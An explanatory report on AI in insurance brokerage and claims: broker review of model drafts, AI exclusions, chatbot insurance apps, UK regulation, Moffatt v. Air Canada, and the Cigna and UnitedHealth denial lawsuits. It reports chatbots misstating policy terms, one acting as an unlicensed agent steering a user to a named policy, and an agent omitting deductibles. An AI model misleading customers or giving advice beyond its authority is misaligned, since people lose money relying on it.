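If a kitchen fire destroys $100,000 of equipment and the clause requires insurance for the full $400,000 value, the insurer pays $100,000 × 300,000 ÷ 400,000 = $75,000, less any deductible. This may surprise the owner, because the loss was well within the $300,000 limit. Many Canadian clauses require insurance for only 80% or 90% of the value, which reduces the penalty.

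| Share of value the clause requires | Amount required | Paid on a $100,000 loss | Left to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $83,333 | $16,667 |
| 80% | $320,000 | $93,750 | $6,250 |

If the fire destroys everything, the insurer pays the $300,000 limit in all three cases and the owner is $100,000 short. Another $100,000 of cover might have cost around $500 a year, at an illustrative rate of 0.5%.

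A current model can do this arithmetic and search for the prices of similar ovens, and a good one may flag that the accounts show an old purchase price. The broker has to establish where the value came from, how old that figure is, and whether the policy pays for new equipment or deducts for wear. For an unusual oven, the broker may need to call the supplier or get an appraisal.

The model can put the three quotes side by side, with deductibles, limits and extensions in the same order, which is tedious work for a person. The broker's time is better spent on what the chosen policy leaves out. Standard property policies commonly exclude mechanical and electrical breakdown, a serious gap for a bakery that depends on its ovens. Stock that spoils when a refrigerator fails may also need separate cover. For each exclusion that could plausibly affect the bakery, the broker should read the clause,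 its definitions and its exceptions, then check the endorsements, because GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance at this work.

In a tip sheet, the Chambre de l'assurance (2025) suggests comparing a tool's results with those of colleagues and other AI systems. A broker can easily use a second model to find disagreements, then read those parts closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models can make the same mistake about an unusual clause.

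The broker should also know who supplied the tool. RIBO's study warned that an insurer's tool might put expected profit ahead of the customer's interests. If the tool ranks its supplier's policy first, the broker needs a reason, based on the policy's price or wording, to choose it.

**Choice of limits.** The bakery sells $800,000 of bread and cakes a year, of which $500,000 is left after flour, packaging and the other costs that would stop if the shop closed. A six-month closure would cost it $250,000 and a twelve-month closure $500,000. The model can calculate both, but the right limit depends on how long a rebuild would take. The broker has to ask about building permits, the wait for new ovens and whether the bakery could rent another kitchen. If the draft assumes six months when a year is realistic, the limit will be half what the bakery needs, even though the arithmetic is correct.

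The owner also has to decide how much risk to keep. Some owners would rather pay a $10,000 deductible than a higher premium, but others would have to close if they had to pay that deductible. The broker should not accept a limit just because it matches last year's.

The model is probably most useful for explaining the coverage to the owner. It can restate a co-insurance clause in three plain sentences using the bakery's own figures. The broker has to remove any phrase that promises more than the policy does, such as "fully covered for equipment", and check that the letter mentions the important exclusions and the options the owner turned down. The broker should still talk to the owner, because someone who seems to understand "co-insurance" may think it means sharing the premium.

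### Should a broker read everything?

Checking a recommendation this way might take half an hour, plus any phone calls. A shorter check would be hard to justify for the bakery, because a valuation error could cost it $100,000. It is less clear whether a licensed broker should also read every renewal reminder and request for an invoice.

Suppose a brokerage's models draft 100 coverage recommendations and 1,900 routine letters a month. A proper check takes 30 minutes for a recommendation and 3 minutes for a letter, so reviewing everything takes 50 + 95 = 145 hours, but the firm's licensed broker has only 60 hours available. If the broker still approves everything and shortens each review proportionally, each recommendation gets about 12 minutes. That is enough time to check the premium and the spelling but probably not the exclusions. The firm would formally comply with its own policy, but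 much of the review would be nominal.

If the broker reviewed by risk, they would spend 50 hours checking all the recommendations properly and the other 10 checking a sample of 200 routine letters, a little over a tenth of those letters. Given the costs of each kind of error, that looks like a much better use of the same 60 hours.

This approach has some support from regulators. Quebec's guideline scales controls to risk, and the JFSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) includes a "materiality ladder" for different uses. RIBO's own study recommended accuracy checks and human oversight "especially for high-stakes advice".

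One argument for reading every letter is that reading only some of them requires someone to sort them first. "Your new van is on the policy from Monday" looks like routine correspondence, but if it is wrong, the bakery has an uninsured van on the road. A busy firm will also be tempted to classify more and more of its work as routine. And reading everything may take less time than it seems, because a broker who knows the client can skim a short letter in less than three minutes and notice that the van belongs to the owner's brother, which a reviewer working through a sample would not know.

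These objections are good reasons to sort carefully, but they don't justify a rule that the firm lacks the hours to follow. A sensible approach is for a licensed broker to read any text about a particular client's cover before it goes out, however short it is, including the letter about the van. Ordinary software can help by holding back any letter that mentions a limit, an exclusion or a change to the policy, though it will miss some. The firm can then review only a sample of the reminders and requests for invoices.

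RIBO's word "oversee" seems to allow this. But Da Costa's advice to review all outputs is safer for a firm that doesn't want to argue about what the word means, and it may suit a brokerage that sends only 50 letters a week.

Making a licensed broker responsible helps even when the review is imperfect, because the client knows whom to call and the Registered Insurance Brokers of Ontario (RIBO) knows whose conduct to examine. The danger is that a firm will rely on the broker's approval without allowing enough time for the review. Reviewers often don't set their own workload, so RIBO would do better to examine the hours a firm allows for review as well as the conduct of whoever approved the recommendation. Even a reviewer with enough time will miss some errors, and the firm needs insurance for those.

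### Errors and omissions insurance and AI exclusions

Brokers in Ontario must carry errors and omissions insurance, according to a fact sheet from RIBO. A traditional policy covers negligent professional services and doesn't mention AI. If the broker sends the bakery a recommendation with the wrong equipment limit, the claim is about bad advice, so it should make little difference whether the broker, a junior colleague or a model wrote the first draft.

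An AI exclusion changes that. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, including AI-generated content and a firm's inadequate AI training or procedures. An insurer could use wording this broad to refuse the bakery's claim even if a broker had reviewed the draft for half an hour. The broker would then pay for the defence as well as any damages. The broker might recover little by suing the vendor, because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability.

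Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage and usually leave professional mistakes to errors and omissions cover, so the exclusions matter more to a broker's clients than to the broker. If the bakery's website chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, such an exclusion could leave the bakery without cover for the customer's injury, so a broker comparing quotes now has to check for one.

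These examples show that AI exclusions exist and that insurers can readily adopt them, but not how many brokers' own policies contain one. Utica National's advice suggests that at least some errors and omissions insurers would rather guide how agents use AI than exclude it. The insurer recommends limits on what chatbots do, staff training, periodic review of conversations and a clear route to a licensed person.

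An AI exclusion can remove cover for work a broker did before accepting it. Errors and omissions policies are usually written on a claims-made basis, which means that the policy in force when the client complains applies, even if the mistake happened years earlier. Suppose the broker sends the bakery's letter in 2026, accepts an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal, and hears about the fire in 2029. The exclusion could leave the broker without cover for the letter, even though the policy had no such exclusion in 2026. Brokers should therefore resist a broad exclusion even if they plan to stop using AI, or at least ask for one that doesn't apply to earlier work.

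A brokerage that writes "licensed staff review all AI output" on its own insurance application, but reviews only a tenth of it, gives its insurer an argument for refusing a claim that might otherwise have been covered. Writing "licensed staff review all coverage recommendations and a sample of routine letters" sounds less reassuring but is much safer if it is true.

### Records that help a defence

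To win a negligence claim, the bakery would ordinarily have to prove that the broker fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the loss. Good records are relevant to both points. If the broker advised a $400,000 limit and the owner chose $300,000 to save money, a signed note saying so may end the dispute. Without it, a judge has to choose between two people's memories of a phone call several years earlier.

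RIBO's guidance on mandatory disclosures already requires brokers to give clients written confirmation of their discussions. The Chambre de l'assurance recommends proper records wherever AI assists with a decision or recommendation. For the bakery, a useful file would hold:

- the owner's answers in the owner's own words, as well as the model's summary;
- the source and date of the $400,000 valuation;
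- the exact policy wordings and endorsements that the model and the broker used;
- the model's draft, the name and version of the tool, and the letter as sent;
- the broker's name, the date of the review and a line on what the broker checked or changed;
- the options the owner declined, with the owner's written confirmation.

Keeping the draft with the final letter lets the broker show what the review changed. If the recommended limit was $300,000 in the draft and $400,000 in the letter, the difference is good evidence that somebody exercised judgment. The firm can't rely on regenerating the draft later, because the model's output varies and the vendor may have replaced the model.

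The same records can also hurt the firm. A log might show that the broker opened a 40-page policy and approved the recommendation 20 seconds later, and did so 60 times that afternoon. The bakery's lawyer would use that as evidence of inadequate review. Firms should still keep logs, because a firm with no evidence of review is hardly better off, and its principal could have used the log to discover the problem before the fire. But a firm should be wary of a system that records only a click on "reviewed".

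### Claims over AI output so far

Lawyers discuss possible claims against intermediaries over AI output, but neither Cardy's reported remarks at a July 2025 webinar nor Da Costa's February 2026 article names a case against a broker. The closest Canadian precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about a fare. Disciplinary cases also seem scarce. The Chambre de la sécurité financière, a Quebec self-regulatory body, reported no disciplinary decisions related to AI use, according to Insurance Portal's *Advisors must manage the risks of artificial intelligence*.

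This is weak evidence that the advice has been good. Most professional liability claims settle, usually privately, and a client who receives a wrong recommendation may never learn that a model drafted it. Losses also take time to appear. If the bakery bought its $300,000 equipment limit this year, the owner might not discover the mistake until a fire in 2030.

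## When the client deals with the model directly: insurance apps in chatbots

The owner of the Ontario bakery sees the model's text only after a broker has read it, but someone who shops for insurance in a chatbot sees the model's answer immediately. Any check therefore has to be built into the tool or come afterwards, when the customer may already have acted.

### Quotes inside ChatGPT

In early February 2026 two companies opened insurance apps inside ChatGPT. The app from Insurify, an American online agent that compares car insurance, lets drivers ask questions in plain language, see personalised quotes and read customer feedback, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026). The app from Tuio, a Spanish home insurer, runs on WaniWani's software, asks about the home in conversation and returns a price. Tuio promised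 that customers would "soon" be able to buy in the chat too, according to Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT* (2026). At launch neither app sold policies inside ChatGPT, and Insurify's customers had to finish on its website, as Divine reports in *Stock Shock*.

Insurance apps in ChatGPT generally work much as Axlerod does. The company's ordinary pricing software calculates the price and the model writes the text around it, so a correct price can come with a wrong explanation. The model can also give the software a wrong fact, such as that someone lives in the house all year, and the software then returns an accurate price for the wrong risk.

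Roast's *Tuio* reproduces Tuio's app listing, which describes an app that mainly provides information. The app breaks down what a policy includes and can include, defines terms, and lets the customer design a "potential" policy without commitment. One of the terms is "aesthetic restoration", which typically pays to replace undamaged tiles so that they match the repaired ones. The customer still has to decide whether that cover is worth paying for.

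According to Tuio's description in Insurance Times, its app returns a quote in real time, so a person has no time to check it. Insurify's customers pass to a licensed firm's website when they buy, where they can fill in a form without speaking to anyone.

Brokers faced a much smaller immediate threat of losing customers than investors seemed to fear. On 9 February, shares in the broker WTW fell 12.1%, their worst day since November 2008. But Divine reports an analyst's estimate that the business most exposed to AI at Gallagher, another large broker, is about 1% of its revenue. In March, WaniWani's co-founder said ChatGPT was still poor at suggesting the right app, so users had to install the app or type its name.

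Even so, Tuio's co-chief executive said that month that about 15% of its new customers came through ChatGPT, and that this traffic converted about four times as well as traffic from Google. Insurance Post's *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app* reports both figures, which are Tuio's own. Anyone who installs an insurance app is probably close to buying already.

An intermediary can also lose control of how an assistant presents its quotes. In September 2026 Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its comparison platform because Muse's results left out limits, deductibles, discounts and eligibility details (Hinton, 2026, *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*). A customer who sees only "$90" and "$110" will naturally pick the $90 policy, even if its deductible is $2,000.

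Liberate, whose AI answers calls for insurers and agencies, limits its AI to an earlier stage of the sale. Its chief executive, Amrish Singh, told Hinton that the AI collects information but may not give quotes, because it has no licence. A licensed agent has to verify the information before binding a policy. The AI also passes a call to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, typically "in the higher 90s". How strict that is depends on how often the AI is right when its confidence is 95%.

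### Freedom Insurance's van customers

Insurance Age's *One Sure first broker to roll out with AI programme from CDL* reports that van customers of Freedom Insurance, a British motor broker, can change their policies at any hour through a chat in its self-service portal, without human intervention. The software company CDL supplies the system.

Freedom's customers leave the chat with an altered contract, so changing a policy there is more consequential than getting a quote, though it sounds more routine. A quote commits nobody, and someone can still correct it before the customer buys.

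This hardly matters for a new phone number. But a plumber could type, "My son might drive it at weekends, and I've picked up some parcel work." British van policies usually distinguish between carrying your own tools and delivering other people's goods for payment. If the system adds the son and ignores the parcels, the plumber gets a confirmation but has no cover for deliveries. The word "might" is also a problem, because the son is either on the policy or not.

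A web form would force the plumber to choose from fixed options, which is safer once he reaches the right page. But if he clicked on "add a driver", he might never reach the question about how the vehicle is used, whereas the chat gave him a chance to mention the parcels. The best design probably combines the two. The model turns the customer's words into entries on a form, the customer sees the old and new entries side by side, and ordinary software checks whether the insurer allows each change. If a fact fits none of the entries, a person should look at it.

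### When information becomes advice or unlicensed selling

Tuio, Insurify and Freedom are insurance businesses that answer to regulators, but a customer can also ask a general chatbot without using an insurance app. Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* describes two prompts that the law firm's team gave a popular chatbot. The team calls the test unscientific. It is undated but seems to be from the second half of 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

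In the first prompt, the team posed as someone in Austin, Texas, with a 2021 BMW X3, who works from home and rarely drives more than ten miles. The chatbot recommended "full coverage", named insurers to try for quotes and suggested a comparison tool. It put the average cost in Austin at about $3,490 a year, but a leading insurer's full coverage at about $66 a month, or $792 a year, which is less than a quarter of the average. A human agent would want to know what kind of driver pays that price.

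In the second prompt, the team asked the chatbot to act as a personal insurance agent and said they would rely on its guidance. The chatbot agreed, recommended a named policy with specific limits and deductibles, estimated the premium at $75 to $110 a month, and offered to help with the insurer's quote form. Neither prompt had mentioned the driver's age, accident record or savings, all of which an agent would need to price the policy or judge how much liability cover the driver needs.

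In the United States, a person or business needs a licence to "sell", "solicit" or "negotiate" insurance. Husch Blackwell uses Arizona's definitions:

- To sell is to exchange an insurance contract for money or its equivalent on an insurer's behalf.
- To solicit is to attempt to sell insurance, or to ask or urge someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company.
- To negotiate is to advise a buyer directly about the benefits or terms of a particular contract, but only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers.

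The first reply was fairly general, and Husch Blackwell compares it to the recommendations that financial publications print for all their readers. The second looks much more like soliciting, because it steered one person towards one insurer's policy. The second reply is harder to call negotiating. The chatbot gave advice about a particular contract, but it may not meet the last condition, because a general chatbot neither sells insurance nor obtains it.

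Insurance apps could weaken that defence. If a chatbot advises a driver to take a policy and then fetches the quote through an app, a regulator could argue that the chatbot's owner is helping to obtain insurance. The owner would probably answer that the licensed company behind the app provides that help. Husch Blackwell does not predict how regulators would rule. The second prompt did invite the chatbot to play an agent, but real customers make similar, usually shorter, requests.

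For a licensed intermediary, the greater danger is that its chatbot makes a coverage recommendation the firm didn't intend, rather than that it acts without a licence. A firm that offers only non-advised sales has to test how its chatbot responds when customers keep asking which policy to buy, because they often will.

### The British position after the Mills Review

In Britain, a firm needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising on insurance, "by way of business". In July 2026 *The Mills Review*, which the FCA had commissioned, reported that general chatbots can give personal recommendations much like regulated advice while staying outside the FCA's remit (Mills, 2026). Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the problem within three to six months, so by January 2027 at the latest.

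Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) explains that the usual tests fit badly because the company that develops a general model hasn't set out to give financial advice, and the user hasn't engaged an adviser. It is therefore an open question whether anyone is advising by way of business. The case for regulation would be stronger if a chatbot's owner took a fee for each customer it sent to an insurer, and Mills expects referral arrangements and paid placement to develop.

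The FCA holds that people who use general AI tools aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts there are legal complications. In October, Nikhil Rathi told Parliament that general information falls outside the rules. By then the FCA was urging AI providers to explain the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance more clearly, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

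Even a prompt review may not settle the matter for insurance, because Mills lists savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt as its subjects but leaves out insurance. The omission is odd, since he uses insurance to illustrate how AI agents might develop. In his example, a consumer asks whether their premium is too high, the agent compares policies and identifies exclusions, and later it switches the consumer to a better policy.

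A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* treats it as settled that the FCA will review its remit, but Mills left that decision to the FCA. Hassans doubts that simply extending the rules to every general model would work, because developers would probably make their models refuse questions about money, and people would lose good answers along with bad ones.

A customer can move from an insurer's service to a chatbot's own answers without noticing. Suppose a British insurer's app quotes for £50,000 of contents cover inside a chatbot, and the customer then asks the chatbot whether that is enough. The quote comes from an authorised firm, and the customer can complain about that firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The answer appears in the same window and tone, but it may come from the general model alone. Mills warns that in such integrations, consumers may not know whether the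 financial firm, the platform or the model's developer is responsible.

An authorised firm can't stop customers from asking the chatbot about its quotes, but it can reduce confusion over whose answers they are reading. It can have its app answer those questions, or tell customers before they leave the app that later answers don't come from the firm.

### What people say about trust and what they do

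Mills commissioned a nationally representative survey of 5,026 UK adults. Of those who had done at least one financial task, 16% used AI to help, mainly for information or suggestions. Of all respondents, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice and 36% disagreed, but 57% of those already using AI for financial services agreed. Good experiences may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to use it.

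Only 40% of the survey's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if advice from a general AI service went wrong. The other 60% either thought they had some protection or didn't know.

Mills classed 7% of adults as "over reliant" because they had little confidence in their own ability to use AI but weren't very critical of its output. The survey recorded what these people think of AI but didn't test whether they would accept a wrong answer. Some of them may check everything with a relative, while some of the 43% whom Mills classed as sceptics may still follow a chatbot's advice when they are tired and their renewal is due.

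Other answers show how hard it is to infer behaviour from attitudes. Among AI users, 71% trusted AI to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Those views are compatible if people check what they read, but a survey of attitudes can't establish whether they do. A fifth of adults also said they would use AI that acts by itself within goals they set, though it is easier to say so in a survey than to let AI act on a bank account. The survey's results surprised Andrew Ruddle, the FCA's head of insurance market analysis and policy, according to Insurance Age's *FCA head of insurance surprised by consumer AI buying appetite*.

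In *Money Talks* (2025), FCA researchers Ahmed, Almond and colleagues measured how people behaved when choosing a savings account in a simulation. One group could read a page of questions and answers, another had the page and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The researchers also varied whether a person or a language model had written the guidance. Chatbot users could only pick from fixed questions with prepared answers.

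The people with only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account than either of the other groups, and adding the chatbot to the page didn't help. Yet both groups that had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

This may be partly because most people didn't use the chatbot much, so they saw less information. But even heavy users chose worse than people with the page. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and the heavy users may have been the most confused. The study is also weak evidence about current models, which can answer a question in the customer's own words. It does show that asking customers whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to tell whether it helps them.

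Automated advice can also work well. Ahmed and colleagues cite a randomised trial that the FCA published in 2022, in which a simple robo-advice tool significantly improved borrowers' decisions about repaying debt. On average, people were willing to pay more for that kind of advice than they gained from it, perhaps to avoid the worry of deciding.

The savings pilot didn't test whether people follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave tested this in a 2026 paper that Mills cites, using reasoning puzzles instead of financial products. They secretly made an AI assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People who could consult it did better than people working alone when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

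Insurance customers might do worse than the puzzle-solvers because a missed exclusion is harder to spot than a mistake in a short puzzle, or better because they have more at stake and can read the policy. A good test would be to give real shoppers a recommendation with a planted error, such as a policy that excludes the customer's flat roof, and count how many would buy it. Researchers could then add a warning or an offer to speak to a broker and see whether the count fell.

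Debt advisers and consumer groups told Mills about people who had got incorrect information from general AI services before seeking help. The advisers then had to steer them back to a safer course. These reports can't show how often this happens, because they leave out people who acted on a wrong answer and never sought help. Mills notes that misinformation can keep influencing people even after someone corrects it. Professionals who review model output face a similar problem, but they have training and usually the policy in front of them.

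### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and a broker's chatbot

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline refused his claim because it didn't give the discount retroactively. It later argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

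The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means a careless false statement that causes financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal still held the airline liable because it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

The ruling came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and whose decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. PYMNTS therefore overstates the ruling when it concludes that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems state. But the reasoning is persuasive, and a broker whose own chatbot misstates a policy term should expect to lose if it argues that it isn't responsible for the chatbot's error. If anything, the broker is in a weaker position than the airline, because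 customers consult brokers specifically to learn what policies cover.

A client would find it harder than Moffatt did to prove the loss. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares. Suppose a broker's chatbot tells a homeowner that a policy covers flooding, and it doesn't. After a flood, the homeowner has to show what they would have done with the right answer. If another insurer would have covered the house for £200 more and the homeowner would have paid it, the loss may be the whole cost of the flood. If no insurer would have covered the house, the wrong answer may have caused little of the loss, unless the homeowner would have moved or built a flood wall.

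The broker would also point to the policy document, which the homeowner received and could have read. This resembles the airline's argument about its other web page but is somewhat stronger, because the policy is the contract itself. The argument gets weaker the more the broker promotes the chatbot as an easy way to understand the policy.

*Moffatt* offers the least guidance on chatbots that belong to someone else, because Air Canada's chatbot was on its own website. When ChatGPT describes a policy that a broker's app supplied, the broker wrote neither the description nor the software that produced it. A court would probably look at what the app sent and who the customer could reasonably believe was answering. If the app supplied the correct exclusion and the model left it out, the broker has a decent defence, provided it kept a record of what the app sent. Amrish Singh, whose company sells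 AI to the industry, told Hinton that nobody yet knows who is responsible when coverage turns out to be wrong.

### When the conversation should pass to a person

A firm can't have a broker read every message in a chat, so it has to rely on escalation triggers. These are the most useful ones for an intermediary's chatbot:

| Trigger | Example | How well software can detect it | What the person does |
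|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a recommendation | "Which one would you pick?" | Fairly well, though customers phrase it in many ways | Advises, or explains that the firm doesn't give advice |
| Conflicting facts | The customer lives in the flat, then mentions a tenant | Well, if the system stores each fact separately | Finds out which is true |
| Sign of vulnerability | A recent bereavement, or repeated confusion about a simple term | Unevenly, because many people mention nothing | Slows down and offers a call or a letter |
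| Possible claim | "The pipe burst this morning" | Fairly well | Helps the customer notify the insurer |
| Cut to existing cover | Removing theft cover, or cancelling | Very well, because it is a definite action | Checks that the customer understands what will go |

Requests for a recommendation are awkward to handle because most customers want one. If the chatbot stops every time a customer asks, people will learn to avoid the question or leave. A firm can often help without a handover by having the chatbot state how the policies differ, such as "Only the second one covers accidental damage." If the customer still wants to know which to buy, a broker should answer.

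Triggers also interrupt customers who don't need a person. In an invented example, a broker's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a month, of which 60 have a problem that needs a person. The triggers catch 45 of these but also interrupt 255 ordinary conversations. At 12 minutes each, the 300 handovers take 60 hours. If a fifth of the customers give up while waiting, 36 of the 60 who needed help get it, and 51 people with no problem leave without a policy. A firm can measure most of these figures for its own chatbot.

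Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 51 customers do next. If they buy from a competitor, the firm loses some commission and the customers lose a few minutes. If they give up on insurance, the triggers have left them unprotected. Many people already lack cover. Mills cites FCA figures showing that only 28% of renters have contents insurance and 30% of adults have protection policies, such as life or income cover.

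Brokers would struggle to fix this with people alone, because the commission on a small policy pays for very little conversation. A £100-a-year contents policy at 20% commission, for example, earns the broker £20. For customers with such policies, the realistic alternative to the chatbot is often a comparison site or nothing. A chatbot that explains a deductible properly late at night improves on that, even if it sometimes gets an exclusion wrong.

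The same error does more damage to someone who already has good cover. A renter with no insurance who buys a policy with a missed exclusion is still better off after most thefts and fires, though they may have paid for cover they can't use. A homeowner who replaces a policy that covers flooding with a cheaper one that doesn't is worse off than if they had never used the chatbot. So a chatbot should ask early whether the customer already has a policy. It can let a first-time buyer of cheap, simple cover go ahead, with the exclusions clearly shown and a broker available by phone. If the customer is replacing a policy, it can hold the purchase until a person has compared the two.

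## Claims: algorithm-assisted denials at US health insurers and the laws that followed

Two of the best-documented disputes over software used in deciding whether insurers pay claims come from American health insurance. Cigna's system compared billing codes with a list, and UnitedHealth's predicted how long patients would need care. Neither was a generative model, and both belonged to insurers rather than intermediaries. The disputes matter to brokers because doctors were formally part of the process, and the lawsuits are about whether those doctors decided anything.

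### Cigna's list of approved tests

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

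Cigna called the system PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed tests and treatments alongside the illnesses for which it would accept each one. After a patient had received care, software compared the claim with the list. If the treatment didn't match the illness, the software marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

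Refusing a claim under the older process required a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid for cheap tests without reviewing the claims. PxDx lowered the cost of refusing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

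Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One person could do that in two and a half working weeks. If the directors signed in batches, nobody looked at any individual claim, so each patient got less than even 1.2 seconds of attention.

These figures come from internal documents, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the refusal rate is unknown. The figures also don't show how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, says it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would add to the cost of medicine.

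Cigna told ProPublica that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

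Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, something a patient can hardly document without the test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients reach independent review, and Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

### The case in California

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the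 button" conflicts with the plain language of such a promise. He added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a request and so cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling explains well why nominal review falls short, but it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, because a judge at that stage has to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The judge considered evidence on one point and sided with Cigna. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that three of the six named plaintiffs had received none, so PxDx had not been used on their claims. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, and those three lost their claims about the system. Patients evidently find it hard to tell how an insurer reached a refusal, so a broker disputing one should ask the insurer early how it was made.

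The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The surviving claims, under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law, concern how Cigna made its decisions.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. The schedule then in force put the trial in November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

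### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. These plans pay for rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay for as long as the patient needs skilled care. A tool called nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need that care by comparing them with past patients.

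The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes their allegation that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. They say UnitedHealth stopped paying at about the date the tool predicted, regardless of what the patient's doctors advised. The complaint also alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

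A UnitedHealth spokesperson said nH Predict doesn't make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company asked the court to deal first with whether it had used the tool "in place of physician medical directors", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). That question leaves out the possibility that the tool formally replaced nobody because a physician signed every refusal, but with the tool's estimate in view and good reason to follow it.

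The complaint's best-known figure is that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but it also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800 refusals. The error rate across all refusals may be much lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a reviewer on appeal may see records that the first one lacked. Even a much lower rate would be serious. If a tenth of the unreviewed refusals were wrong, 9,980 patients would have gone without money the plan owed them.

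In February 2025 the judge let the breach-of-contract claims continue and dismissed others that federal Medicare law overrides. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to narrow the exchange of evidence. In March 2026 it ordered the company to produce all or some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

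By August the two sides were disputing the plaintiffs' claim for a partial refund of their premiums, on the theory that they had overpaid for plans UnitedHealth didn't honour. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts may not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth had waited too long. As in the Cigna case, no court has yet found how much the doctors relied on the software.

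### Laws that reserve refusals for a clinician

Before either lawsuit, California had a rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Judge Drozd let the plaintiffs rely on that rule.

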